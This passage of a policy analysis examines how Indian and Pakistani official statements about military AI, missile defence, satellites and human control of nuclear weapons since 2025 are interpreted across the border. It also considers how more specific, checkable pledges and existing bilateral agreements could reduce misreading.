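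Other official descriptions do not match. *Atmanirbhar Bharat*, on the prime minister's website, PMINDIA, gives one aim of the mission as "enhancing India's offensive capabilities". The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, called it a multi-level missile defence system, according to *Raksha Mantri inaugurates an Advanced Weapon System Complex at DRDL, Hyderabad* on his website. A Pakistani analyst could quote an official Indian source to describe the mission as offensive, and an Indian diplomat could quote another to describe it as defensive.

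"Hit back" is ambiguous too. It could mean that India would retaliate after an attack, as most states would, or that the same network would trace an incoming missile to its launcher and destroy the launcher within minutes. If the launcher belonged to Pakistan's nuclear forces, destroying it would be a counterforce strike.

In *Stability under Pressure*, a memo for the French Institute of International Relations, the Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar (2026) argues against Indian missile defence in general, on the grounds that missile defences and precise conventional weapons will push Pakistan to protect its ability to retaliate. Suppose the shield has three layers, and each independently stops 60 per cent of the missiles that reach it. About 6 per cent would get through all three. If Pakistan fired 50 missiles, the chance of at least one arriving would be 96 per cent. If an Indian attack had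 already left Pakistan with only three, the chance would be 18 per cent. In practice the layers might share radars and fail together, so India could not count on the chance being that low. Soviet leaders likewise objected that Reagan's shield could be used to stop the few missiles left after a first strike.

Which places India protects first also matters. Defences around its missile bases would help India retaliate without weakening Pakistan's threat to retaliate, while defences around cities would weaken that threat. Modi promised to protect both kinds of place but did not say in what order.

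In the same speech he repeated that India would no longer distinguish terrorists from those who support them, and boasted that in May "the enemy had no inkling of what weapons and capabilities we possessed". A Pakistani officer listening to all this would have heard promises to punish Pakistan for terrorist attacks and to blunt its retaliation, along with some pride in having surprised it. Akhtar takes India's policy on terrorism as an attempt to put the blame for any escalation on Pakistan.

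India's case is also strong. Pakistan had fired missiles and drones at India three months earlier, and any government in that position would want better air defences, whether or not it planned to attack anyone. Indian planners might also have China in mind, but China's arsenal is much larger than Pakistan's, so a system built against both would probably work better against Pakistan.

Some of the hardware exists. On 23 July 2026 India flew a new long-range air defence missile, the Kusha, for the first time. The defence research agency, DRDO (2026), reported that it successfully intercepted an electronically simulated target. The flight came eleven months after Modi's speech, too soon for engineers to have developed the missile in response. If the Kusha becomes part of the shield, Modi will have put a new name on work already under way, much as the Soviet defence industry did in 1985.

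### "Autonomous munitions" at the Security Council

At a UN Security Council debate on AI and international security on 24 September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, cited the May fighting as an example of the dangers of AI. He said "one nuclear-armed state" had used "autonomous munitions and high-speed dual-capable cruise missiles" against another. Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025) reports that he wanted a ban on applications without "meaningful human control" and warned that AI must not become "a tool of coercion".

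An "autonomous" munition might fly a route by itself, search for a radar by itself, or attack without anybody's approval. Chauhan's later account of drones that India sent to look for radars around Sargodha supports the first two meanings and leaves the third open. It also does not show that the drones used AI, since missiles were already homing in on radar signals in the 1960s. The cruise missiles raise a different worry about whether a warhead is nuclear, which has little to do with how much a machine decides. Asif put the two together, and a listener could easily have concluded that India had attacked with AI-controlled nuclear missiles.

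India's representative, Sibi George, answered in the same debate without naming Pakistan. He said that "a country in our neighbourhood" had sponsored terrorism "under the nuclear overhang for decades" (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*). He also said that India had a framework for evaluating whether defence AI was trustworthy, but he did not say whether a person had approved each attack in May. Asif wanted a ban, while George wanted states to "appropriately regulate" military AI and to avoid stigmatising technologies, which would leave India free to develop nearly anything.

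A Pakistani reader can reasonably conclude that India used weapons with some autonomy, would not explain who controlled them and did not want a ban. An Indian reader can just as reasonably conclude that a weaker rival was trying to restrict a technology in which India may be ahead, and to draw attention away from the massacre that began the crisis. Indians also had reason to doubt Asif's statement, because he had given conflicting accounts of the reported National Command Authority meeting in May.

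Pakistan repeated the charge a month later in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, in a statement that misprints the year as 2024. This time it called the weapons "autonomous loitering munitions", which narrows down the type. The repetition adds little evidence about the weapons because both statements came from the same government.

George's phrase "nuclear overhang" appeared again in June 2026, this time in an accusation against India. In *Denying Space for War in South Asia*, Kazmi (2026), a Pakistani brigadier, writes that India "continues to search for usable space for coercion under the nuclear overhang", meaning that India looks for ways to strike Pakistan that are too small to bring a nuclear reply. George had used the phrase to mean that Pakistan sponsors terrorists because its nuclear weapons deter India from responding. Each accusation gives the person making it a reason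 to distrust the other side's assurances about new weapons.

### Two remarks about AI itself

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Chandrika Kaushik, a senior DRDO official, told an Indian television channel that AI was already an operational necessity for India's defence. NDTV's *'Human Brain Would...': DRDO Chief On How AI Helps Defence Forces* adds that AI helps systems learn and build up "a form of operational wisdom" faster than a human brain easily could.

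A foreign analyst would need to read that report carefully. The phrase about wisdom comes from a summary NDTV's AI wrote, so it may not be what Kaushik said. The headline calls her the agency's chief, but the article gives her title as director general, and in January DRDO had named Samir V. Kamat as its chairman. Someone who read only the headline and summary could report to Islamabad that the head of Indian defence research had praised machines for outthinking people. The phrase "operational necessity" does not identify a task.

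On 19 November 2026 the head of Pakistan's navy, Admiral Naveed Ashraf, told graduating air force cadets that autonomous systems, AI and information warfare had "reshaped the very texture of how battles are fought and won". According to Geo News' *Armed forces ready to meet modern warfare challenges, says naval chief* (2026), he said the armed forces understood these changes and were ready for them, and that the navy had made significant progress in adopting new technologies, but he did not name any of those technologies.

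Ashraf's speech is about as close as a real official has come to the invented minister's promise "to meet every threat", and it omits the same details. No Indian official or analyst seems to have responded in public, and the speech contained little to respond to. Nearly every navy now makes similar statements at graduations, so the speech should barely change anyone's estimate of Pakistan's intentions.

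A month earlier, Pakistan's foreign ministry had reacted quickly and angrily to an Indian statement that was not about AI. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan condemns Indian defence minister's remarks threatening military aggression* (2026) reports that the ministry warned of a forceful response to any attack and told India to abandon its "dangerous rhetoric". The two cases suggest that officials can tell a threat from a platitude, but two cases are limited evidence, and an Indian naval analyst may have recorded Ashraf's remarks internally without any public response.

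### Satellites and Chinese help

Answering a question at a Delhi think tank on 27 November 2026, India's new Chief of Defence Staff, General N. S. Raja Subramani, said that Pakistan's space programme was improving with Chinese help and that India would have to prepare for the consequences. The two main reports of his answer differ on how certain he was.

| Subject | The New Indian Express | Prokerala |
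|---|---|---|
| China's surveillance and navigation capabilities | "will be available to the Pakistanis" | "could potentially be leveraged by Pakistan" |
| Turkish help | India must "take for granted" that it will come | It is "reasonable to expect" it |

Both outlets present these words as direct quotations. In the first version, from The New Indian Express' *Pakistan's space capabilities, boosted by China and Turkey* (2026), Subramani treats the worst case as certain. In the second, from *Pakistan-China-Turkey space axis raises new security challenges for India* (2026), which the news agency IANS wrote for Prokerala, he raises a possibility that India should plan for. One of the reports may have tidied up his spoken English, so a Pakistani analyst would need a recording to tell whether India's top officer was alarmed or merely careful.

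The remarks reflect an Indian view that Pakistan's forces are partly an extension of China's. This view combines at least three claims, some better supported than others. The first is that China sells Pakistan equipment, which is well established and acknowledged by Pakistanis. Akhtar expects the growing use of advanced Chinese systems to shift the regional balance. The second is that Pakistan can use Chinese services such as satellite navigation. This is plausible, and such access is fairly easy to arrange. The third is that China would pass on whatever its satellites saw during a war. Subramani's "whatever capability is available" includes this, but China would have reasons to hold some of it back. Sharing its best images would reveal how good its satellites are and might draw it into a conflict it did not choose.

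Pakistan also has aims of its own. Akhtar describes its nuclear forces as a response to India alone, and a government that simply followed Beijing's orders would be an unlikely customer for an American drone company such as Powerus. But an Indian planner can worry about Chinese help without believing that China controls Pakistan, because a Chinese satellite picture would be just as useful to a Pakistani gunner acting for Islamabad as to one acting for Beijing.

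India must prepare for China in any case. Rana (2026) reported in *Pak pacts may fuel 'overconfidence'* that in September 2026 Chauhan, by then retired, called China a broader, long-term challenge that went beyond the disputed border. He still regarded Pakistan's proxy war as a major concern, and he said relations with China could not be hostage to the border dispute. His view differs from one that treats the two neighbours as a single opponent. If Chauhan is right, some Indian programmes that alarm Pakistan have little to do with it.

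India's planned surveillance satellites may be an example. Prokerala reports that India intends to launch 52 over three years for 269.68 billion rupees, or roughly $3 billion. India's space agency would build 21 and private companies would build 31. Cabinet ministers approved the programme in October 2024, so it cannot be a response to the fighting of May 2025, though Subramani pointed to it as part of the answer to Pakistan's progress.

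To Pakistan, a network of that size looks like a way to find mobile missile launchers. If each satellite could photograph a given place once every two days, and the visits were evenly spaced, 52 satellites would produce a picture about every 55 minutes. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could travel more than 25 kilometres between pictures. The satellites would therefore make launchers harder to hide but would not keep them in view, and India would need drones or a lot of luck to follow them between pictures.

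The Pakistani press reported Subramani's warning as good news. Daily Pakistan's *India sees New Strategic Challenge as Pakistan advances Space Capabilities* (2026) appeared the next day, and its headline presents Indian worry as a sign of Pakistani success. If Pakistani officials saw the remarks the same way, they would not want to correct any exaggeration.

### A rocket force and an argument about ambiguity

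Pakistan's prime minister announced the Army Rocket Force Command on 13 August 2025, saying it would have modern technology and be able to strike an enemy from every direction. Small Wars Journal's *Pakistan's Army Rocket Force* (2025) notes that he did not disclose its structure, size or mission, although the official statement did say it would concentrate on conventional missiles. Nuclear missiles stayed with the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

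Pakistan gave more detail in May 2026 at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore. Lieutenant General Nauman Zakaria, whom the organisers introduced as the force's commander, called it "a strictly conventional force" with a chain of command separate from that of the nuclear forces, according to Dawn's *Reimagining deterrence, 28 years after Chagai* (2026). This was useful because the most dangerous question for an Indian officer would be whether an incoming missile was nuclear. But Pakistan also has cruise missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, and an officer watching one approach on radar could not tell which command had fired it.

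Pakistani specialists disagree about how much the new force will help. Akhtar thinks it gives leaders an option between diplomacy and nuclear escalation. Zamir Akram, an adviser to the Strategic Plans Division, told Dawn that there was now more room for conventional war before anyone would use nuclear weapons. But he also warned that new technology had entangled conventional and nuclear weapons, which would make escalation faster and harder to control. Syed Ali Zia Jaffery, of the University of Lahore, wanted stronger conventional forces too, but said that "calculated strategic ambiguity is still a critical part of deterrence". If Pakistan's planners agree with Jaffery, they will continue to leave details out of their statements on purpose, and India will still have to infer them.

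The most alarming Pakistani interpretation of Indian military technology is that India wants to be able to attack Pakistan without fear of retaliation. Some Pakistani scholars say outright that India's new non-nuclear weapons will give it an advantage in a first strike, and list AI among the technologies that worry them. Kazmi's charge of coercion is milder, because a state can coerce its neighbour with limited strikes without trying to disarm it.

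Akhtar accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion that Pakistan should threaten more loudly. She calls instead for "doctrinal discipline" and says Pakistan's modernisation is less about a bigger arsenal than about weapons and command systems that would survive an attack. She also wants back channels that stay open in a crisis and a way for the two governments to check rumours together.

Her concerns about AI go beyond Indian intentions. She expects AI-assisted surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber attacks to give both countries less time for decisions and make it harder for them to tell who did something and why. She says AI-aided disinformation made events harder to verify in May 2025, which is a clearer case of AI doing harm than Asif's autonomous munitions, though a less dramatic one.

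### "Not seeking an arms race"

On 16 September 2026 Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, said that Pakistan respected India's military capabilities but was not seeking an arms race, according to Outlook India's *'We Respect India's Military Capabilities'* (2026). In an interview the same day, reported in Geo News' *Makkah defence pact is defensive, contains no 'regional aspirations', says ISPR chief* (2026), he described the defence pact that Pakistan had signed with Saudi Arabia and Turkey in August as a "collective deterrence". He declined to explain how it would work, saying that no country shares its operational details. He also warned India of catastrophe if it invented a pretext to attack.

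Indian officials had ample grounds for scepticism when Chaudhry denied that Pakistan wanted an arms race. Eleven days earlier, Chauhan had said that Pakistan's new pacts might make it overconfident, and Field Marshal Munir met Powerus on the day of the denial. A hostile state and an ordinary one would both deny wanting an arms race, so the denial alone is almost no evidence of Pakistan's intentions.

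In a security dilemma, both countries could sincerely deny being in an arms race while taking part in one. In October, Pakistan appealed to the UN to prevent a regional arms race while promising to keep up its "necessary" defences, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan urges UN to halt arms race, calls for Kashmir talks* (2026). That promise sets no limit, because a general could call any number of missiles necessary.

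The record partly supports Chaudhry's claim that Pakistan was not racing. SIPRI estimates that, of the three countries' nuclear stockpiles, only Pakistan's did not grow in the year to January 2026. But Pakistan had also created a command for conventional missiles, so people could honestly disagree about whether it was racing, depending on which weapons they meant.

### A wider ambition without AI

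In June 2026 Mazhar Jamil, a retired general who advises Pakistan's National Command Authority, told a seminar that India's long-range missiles were not meant only for Pakistan or China. Hussain (2026), in *India's missile program has wider ambitions*, quotes him as saying that India wanted to be "a global nuclear power capable of threatening major Western capitals". He asked Western governments to take notice. In London in October, he accused India of seeking regional dominance and questioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Neither Hussain nor Dunya News' *NCA adviser says India's policies threaten strategic stability in South Asia* (2026) reports that he mentioned AI.

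Jamil had better evidence than someone who infers ambition from a speech about AI, because a missile's range is hard to fake and other countries can track its tests. But range alone does not show what a missile is for. A missile based near Chennai, in southern India, would need to fly about 5,600 kilometres to reach the Chinese city of Harbin, which is already beyond the usual 5,500-kilometre threshold for an intercontinental missile. Berlin is about 5,800 kilometres from Delhi, so an Indian missile that could reach all of China from a safe distance could nearly reach Germany too. A missile that could fly the 12,000 kilometres from Delhi to Washington would support Jamil's claim much better, because no target in China is that far from India.

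So Pakistani officials can infer a wider Indian ambition without evidence about AI. They also feared a disarming strike before the recent speeches. When Akhtar writes about India's counterforce options, she cites Clary and Narang's 2019 article, which hardly mentions AI. Subramani likewise suspects Chinese help because of satellites and friendly relations between governments rather than AI.

This makes it difficult to say how much alarm remarks about AI have added. Some Pakistani warnings about India since 2025 mention AI, but many of the same people would have issued much the same warnings without it. Better evidence that AI mattered would be a warning that changed after an Indian announcement, or a planner who gave AI as the reason for a decision. Akhtar comes closest, since she says that AI-assisted surveillance makes crises faster, but her argument is about how a war might start by mistake,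 while Jamil's is about what India wants.

### What the readings are evidence of

Asif, George and Subramani spoke for their governments, so their statements are good evidence of what those governments wanted others to hear, but weaker evidence of what the governments believe. Subramani followed his warning by saying that India must improve its own capabilities, and a general who wants money for satellites has a reason to describe the rival's as impressive. Jamil holds an advisory post and may be closer to official thinking than an academic is, but he was asking Western countries for something.

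Essays such as Akhtar's and Kazmi's show which arguments people make in public. A planner at Pakistan's army headquarters in Rawalpindi may have read them, supplied some of their ideas or thought them nonsense. Such essays can also repeat official claims as facts. Akhtar says that Pakistan did not convene the National Command Authority in May 2025, citing a press report of Defence Minister Asif's denial. The report that there was a meeting may be wrong, but his denial is not enough to prove that.

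Several of the statements and weapons of the past two years could not have been responses to the ones they appear to answer, because the dates do not fit.

| Apparent reply | What it seems to answer | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's rocket force, 13 August 2025 | India's missile shield | Modi announced the shield two days later |
| Pakistan's Ababeel missile, which carries several warheads to defeat missile defences | India's missile shield | Pakistan first tested it in 2017 |
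| India's 52 surveillance satellites | The fighting of May 2025 | Ministers approved them seven months before it |
| India's Kusha flight, July 2026 | Modi's speech | Eleven months is too short to develop such a missile |
| Pakistan's Fatah-IV test, May 2026 | India's missile shield | It is the fourth version of an existing series |

Older statements could still have mattered, since India had talked about missile defence for years before Modi gave it a new name, and Akhtar links Pakistan's Ababeel missile to those plans. The fighting of May 2025 probably explains much of what both governments announced that August, because each had just learned what the other's missiles and drones could do. Both also made their announcements around their Independence Days, when leaders like to announce new plans.

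The clearest replies since 2025 have been verbal. George answered Asif in the same debate, and Pakistan's foreign ministry condemned the Indian defence minister's remarks by name. No one has shown that these exchanges led either country to buy or move a weapon.

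## What makes a statement about military AI harder to misread

Although a government cannot control how a rival interprets a speech, it can reduce the number of plausible interpretations by being specific. The invented promise "Our forces will use artificial intelligence to meet every threat" leaves five details open: the system, the task, the date, the target and the degree of human control. If each has three plausible meanings, the promise can be read in 243 ways. Each detail the minister specifies divides that number by three, provided that the rival believes him, but also requires him to give something up.

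### Rewriting the minister's sentence

Suppose the minister starts by naming the task: "Our air force will use artificial intelligence to sort radar tracks, so that its controllers notice approaching aircraft and missiles sooner." This specifies the system and the task, which leaves 27 versions. A sceptical general across the border who believes the statement can rule out that it announced a hacking tool or a drone that hunts for radars, but the air force might still have those too, because the minister did not say that this was its only use of AI. Even the named task might help an attacker, since earlier warning would also improve a missile shield.

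The clearer statement sounds less impressive. Voters may find radar software dull, and the army and navy may ask why the minister left them out. The statement also tells the rival that trying to fool the program is worthwhile, although the rival could probably have guessed that.

Next he excludes some uses: "The program will not choose targets or fire at them, and no AI system will be able to order a nuclear launch." That closes the gap about human control, at least for this program, and leaves nine versions. Readers who believe him can stop worrying that a machine will start a nuclear war by itself, but sceptics gain only a clear statement to hold against him later.

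This exclusion requires some governments to give up a useful option. A system that retaliated automatically might deter an enemy who hoped to kill the country's leaders in a first strike, and the minister has now renounced it. He has also lost deniability, because if somebody finds such a system in five years, he will have lied, whereas the original sentence would only have left it out.

The radar program he has just described could give the first warning of a missile, and his country's leaders would rely on that warning, so he can't truthfully add that AI will play no part in nuclear decisions.

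Finally, the minister promises things that outsiders can observe: "The first radar station will start using the program in March. We will tell our neighbours two weeks before each later station does so, and tell them at once if a missile or drone of ours crosses the border by mistake." This settles the date and leaves three versions, which differ only in whose aircraft the radars watch for. An honest minister might leave that open, because air defences have to watch for every country's aircraft.

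The general still cannot inspect the software, but can see whether each notice arrives. Suppose the general thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the neighbour is hostile, and that half of hostile states and four-fifths of ordinary ones would send every notice for a year. If all the notices arrive, the estimate falls to 29 per cent. If some are missing, it rises to about 63 per cent. The original sentence raised the estimate only from 40 to 43 per cent, and no later event could have contradicted that sentence.

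The minister's promise also carries a risk. In this example, one ordinary state in five misses a notice, perhaps because a contractor was late or a clerk forgot, and then looks more dangerous than if it had promised nothing. The promise gives away little secret information, because large radars transmit and a rival can usually locate them, but it means that others will notice if the minister runs late.

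### Three answers to one request

Governments have had a chance to be this specific. In December 2024, UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, apart from autonomous weapons, which have their own UN talks. The Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) reproduced about thirty replies, including those of India, Pakistan and China. These three governments answered the same request at about the same time, so their replies are easier to compare than speeches to different audiences.

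India's *UNSG Submission* called human judgement and oversight "essential" and said the government was developing the evaluation framework that George later mentioned at the Security Council. Pakistan wrote more, mostly about dangers. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), offered general principles for all countries.

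| Subject | India | Pakistan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Human judgement and oversight are essential | Warns against removing human control in a crisis, and wants a treaty banning weapons that operate without it | "Relevant weapon systems" must be under human control |
| Nuclear command | Not mentioned | Supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned |
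| Transparency | One of five principles for evaluating defence AI | A UN catalogue of military AI, based on what states volunteer | No proposal to disclose anything |
| Its own military AI | The evaluation framework, but no systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

India's "transparency" could mean that Indian officers should be able to see how a program reached its answer, or that other countries should be able to see what military AI India has. The first meaning is much more likely, because the word appears in a list with reliability, safety, fairness and privacy, which are all properties of a well-made program. A foreign diplomat could still mistake it for an offer of openness.

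China's paper says that all countries, and major countries especially, should not seek "absolute military advantage through AI". This sounds like a promise of restraint, but it is advice to everyone, and the paper does not say that China is following it. The wording also rules out only an "absolute" advantage, so a country could still seek the ability to find nine-tenths of a rival's missile launchers, which would frighten that rival.

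Pakistan was the only one of the three to discuss nuclear weapons, and it did so carefully. It wrote that some states had committed themselves to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and called this "a principle Pakistan supports". This falls slightly short of saying that Pakistan's own forces follow the principle, although Pakistan would be embarrassed to be caught violating it. Pakistan was most specific about its fears, warning that using AI for surveillance and data assessment could give "a false sense of confidence" to states considering counterforce strikes.

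A sceptical reader would be rash to conclude that India and China kept quiet about nuclear command because they had something to hide. China's omission, for example, doesn't mean that it rejected human control, since Xi had agreed to it with Biden only five months earlier. The drafters may have thought the subject belonged elsewhere, and "relevant weapon systems" was already a stock Chinese phrase.

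### Resolution 80/23 and three abstentions

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/23, deals only with AI in nuclear command networks. In it, member states demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these networks until nuclear weapons are eliminated. They also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that AI would not by itself start a decision to use nuclear weapons, and to inform "relevant forums" voluntarily about how they had implemented this. The resolution is not legally binding, and any disclosure is "without prejudice to national security", so a government can withhold any information it chooses.

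The term "nuclear-weapon States" leaves unclear even which countries the Assembly was urging. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it covers only the five countries that tested a bomb before 1967, which include China but not India or Pakistan. But India calls itself "a responsible nuclear weapon State", and it could keep using that title while saying that the Assembly's paragraph does not apply to it.

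The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations listed the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against. China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that Pakistan said the resolution ignored risks outside nuclear command and differences in how nuclear-armed states run their command networks and what they disclose about them. It describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the Western powers, who thought the text neglected AI's possible benefits.

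India's reasons are less certain. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, argues that India shares the resolution's aim but wants rules that are made by consensus and bind everybody equally. Ballawar once worked for India's foreign ministry but gives a personal view, so this is an informed guess at the government's motives. The guess fits India's record of objecting to disarmament texts it considers discriminatory.

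France and Britain voted against the resolution, even though its preamble approvingly notes their own policy of human control. The abstentions are therefore weak evidence that any of the three wants machines to launch nuclear weapons, even if it has published no such policy.

Twelve weeks later India became more specific. On 24 February 2026, at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, India (2026) acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises questions" and said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". This was a real change, because Indian envoys had previously refused to discuss the subject with Saalman. The statement closes one of the gaps that a Pakistani planner would worry about, and India gave up almost nothing by making it.

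Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in which steps they cover. A nuclear decision depends on sensors and analysts to report an attack, leaders to choose a response, and crews to carry it out. India's pledge and the one that Xi and Biden made cover the leaders' choice. France and Britain also promise human involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision, which includes the people who interpret the warning and those who fire the missile. A computer program could alert India's prime minister to ten incoming missiles, leaving about six minutes for a human to decide, and this would still satisfy India's wording.

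### Pakistan's proposals and India's reply on force

Pakistan has asked the Conference on Disarmament to take up military AI since 2023. In its submission, Pakistan wanted the conference to set up a working group that would negotiate three kinds of measure:

- A commitment to keep human control and human judgement in decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- A ban on using AI to target nuclear command networks or manipulate their data.
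- Restraint in deploying AI that could start pre-emptive strikes or add to the risk of nuclear escalation.

It also proposed that the UN keep its catalogue of military AI up to date with information that governments volunteer, and possibly create a formal register later. Because a register would be voluntary, a government could truthfully list its programs for scheduling repairs and leave out the one that looks for missile launchers.

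The ban on interfering with nuclear command deserves the most attention. If India broke into the network that carries Pakistan's launch orders, Pakistani officers might think an attack had begun, and the same could happen in reverse. Both countries would therefore benefit from a ban, but neither could easily tell whether the other was obeying it, because a successful intruder leaves few traces. India would give up more than Pakistan by agreeing to the request for restraint, because it has more satellites, drones and money for AI. An Indian official could reasonably see the proposal as an attempt to limit India's advantages by treaty.

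Progress at the conference is also difficult because it works by consensus. Pakistan praises this rule for protecting every state's vital interests, but it also lets India veto Pakistan's proposals. India told members in February that the conference had been unable to start substantive negotiations for many years. Pakistan took over the presidency in August 2026, according to APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026), but the post rotates among members and its holder cannot override an objection. Pakistan's call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which belongs to separate talks, has also made little progress. After the November 2026 round of those talks, governments still had not settled whether any rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

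India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said in Geneva on 15 June 2026 that accountability for decisions on the use of force must stay with humans and "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. He also called for human judgement and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle".

Accountability is different from control. If a commander sends out a drone that chooses which radar to attack, and it hits a school bus, a court can hold the commander responsible even though nobody approved that target. India could therefore keep its word on accountability and still use weapons that choose targets without human approval. Oversight throughout the lifecycle suggests something stricter, but it could mean testing the weapon thoroughly in the factory or having someone watch a screen, ready to stop it. Singh did not say which India had in mind.

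### Can anyone check who is in control?

A pledge of human control is hard for a rival to check because it concerns what would happen inside a guarded building during a launch that everyone hopes will never happen. An inspector could visit a missile base and watch two officers turn their keys, but would learn only how that base worked on that day. A technician could later connect a program that sent the same signal as the keys. To rule this out, the inspector would need to examine the software, wiring and emergency procedures of the whole command network, which no government would show to a rival.

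Governments also have not agreed on what they would be checking. RSIS's list of open questions includes how to define human control and what counts as oversight. Switzerland voted for resolution 80/23, but its delegate complained that the text did not address what ensuring human control of nuclear weapons would involve, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

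The definition matters because a government can keep its pledge even if the human is present but contributes very little. Suppose a warning program raises a serious false alarm once every ten years. If the officers on duty have time to think and reject nine out of ten, a false alarm gets past them about once a century. If they are rushed, trust the machine and reject only half, one gets past them about every twenty years.

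Outsiders can look for indirect evidence. A state that keeps training large crews for its warning centres, writes human approval into its published doctrine or refuses to shorten its launch procedures is probably relying on people. None of this is proof, but a government that dropped several of these practices at once would need to explain why.

South Asia has a worse problem, which verification would not solve. Pakistan's main fear is that India will use AI to find and then destroy Pakistani mobile launchers. Humans would decide whether to launch such a disarming strike, probably after a prime minister and a few advisers had discussed it for hours, so India could carry one out without breaking its pledge.

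A state planning a counterforce strike and a state with no such plan would both willingly promise human control, since neither wants a computer to start the war. The promise should therefore barely change a rival's estimate of hostile intent. It does reduce the fear that a faulty program might launch missiles by accident, but officials who offer it in response to worries about counterforce leave those worries unaddressed.

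To address those worries, a statement would have to limit surveillance or attack. India might promise, for example, that its drones would stay a certain distance from the border in peacetime, which Pakistan could check with radar. Vaynman and Volpe similarly advise regulating behaviour when civil and military tools look alike. Satellites are much harder to limit, because India also needs them to watch China.

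AI might also help verify agreements, as several governments told the Secretary-General and the Assembly noted in resolution 80/23. A program that compared satellite pictures could confirm that India's or Pakistan's launchers were still in their garrisons. But Pakistan fears this same kind of program, because India could also use it to track and target Pakistani launchers.

At a meeting in early December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their nuclear weapons under human control. No nuclear power attended, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

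### Agreements that India and Pakistan already have

India and Pakistan have more experience of making checkable promises to each other than their speeches suggest. The four most relevant arrangements predate the current excitement about AI, and none of them mentions it.

| Arrangement | What each side does | Since May 2025 | How it might cover AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear installations agreement, 1988 | Promises not to attack the other's nuclear installations, and sends a list of its own every January | They exchanged lists on 1 January 2026 | Confirm that the ban includes cyberattacks |
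| Missile-test agreement, 2005 | Gives at least three days' notice of the period in which it will test a ballistic missile | Neither has announced a withdrawal | Add cruise missiles and large drone exercises |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 2007 | Reports at once a nuclear weapons accident that could spread radiation or be mistaken for an attack | Uncertain | Add any missile or drone that strays, whatever the cause |
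| Military hotline | Lets the two directors of military operations talk directly | In use | Ask about an unexplained movement, or explain one |

A hotline lets a government speak to a rival quickly, but the rival may still not believe what it hears. On the afternoon of 10 May 2025, Pakistan's director of military operations used the hotline to call his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing at five o'clock Indian time. The hotline had been less useful three days earlier when, by India's account, its director tried to explain the first strikes to Pakistan and was brusquely refused.

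India and Pakistan have exchanged the lists every January since 1992, and they did so again on the usual day after relations worsened in 2025. That April, India suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus, and Pakistan said it might put all its bilateral agreements with India on hold. The exchange may have survived partly because it demands so little. Each government hands over a document on a fixed date and learns immediately whether the other has done the same, so neither has to trust the other for long.

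The status of the accidents agreement is harder to establish. In 2017 the two governments extended it for five years, until February 2022, and the public record since then is unclear. The stray BrahMos missile flew into Pakistan in March 2022. The agreement might not have applied anyway, because it covers accidents "relating to nuclear weapons" and India treats the BrahMos as conventional. That gap is the best one to close, since a non-nuclear drone with faulty software could cause the same kind of alarm.

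Suppose Pakistan sees a single Indian missile. By the figures used earlier, its officers should put the chance of an attack at 9 per cent on a quiet day. Suppose also that India has promised to call immediately after any accident, and would manage to do so nine times out of ten. It might also call and falsely report an accident in three attacks out of ten, to gain time. If India calls, the chance of an attack falls to about 3 per cent, and if it doesn't, the chance rises to about 41 per cent.

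In a crisis the same call would help much less, lowering the officers' estimate only from 91 per cent to about 77. But with one missile in the air, they would still be better off at 77 per cent with an Indian general on the line than at 99 per cent, where they would be if India had promised to call and didn't. The call would have to come within three or four minutes, whereas India's public explanation in 2022 came two days later.

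Extending the missile-test agreement would also be fairly simple. It covers ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles, which both countries now have in large numbers. An army would have to give only the date and area of a test or drone exercise, so it would disclose nothing about how its drones choose where to fly. The neighbour could then compare the notice with what appeared on its radar.

The lists of installations are a poor model for missile launchers. Giving a reactor's coordinates does no harm because it cannot move and everyone knows where it is, but a mobile launcher's only protection is that its location is secret. The 1988 agreement could still limit some uses of AI. Each side promises not to undertake "any action aimed at" destroying or damaging the other's installations, which on a plain reading already includes a cyberattack, whether a person or a program carries it out. The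 two governments could confirm this in an exchange of letters, but compliance would be much harder to check than the lists are, and the ban would still not cover spying on an installation's computers without damaging them.

The lists are also secret, so only India and Pakistan know whether Pakistan had included any site in the Kirana Hills, where the explosion of May 2025 caused much speculation.

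### The case for saying less

Some officials would consider most of this advice naive. A state may deter attack by leaving its enemies in doubt about what weapons it has, and a weaker state may depend on that doubt. Pakistan's complaint that resolution 80/23 ignored differences in disclosure practices makes sense on these grounds, since a country with fewer weapons has more to lose if every country has to disclose them.

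Exclusions can also backfire by drawing attention to the uses they don't cover. When the minister says that AI will never order a nuclear launch, a sceptical listener may ask why he did not also exclude searching for missile launchers. His original sentence excluded nothing, so nobody had reason to notice that omission. If he then excludes the search for launchers, the listener can ask about submarines, and he will eventually be asked about a use that he wants to keep.

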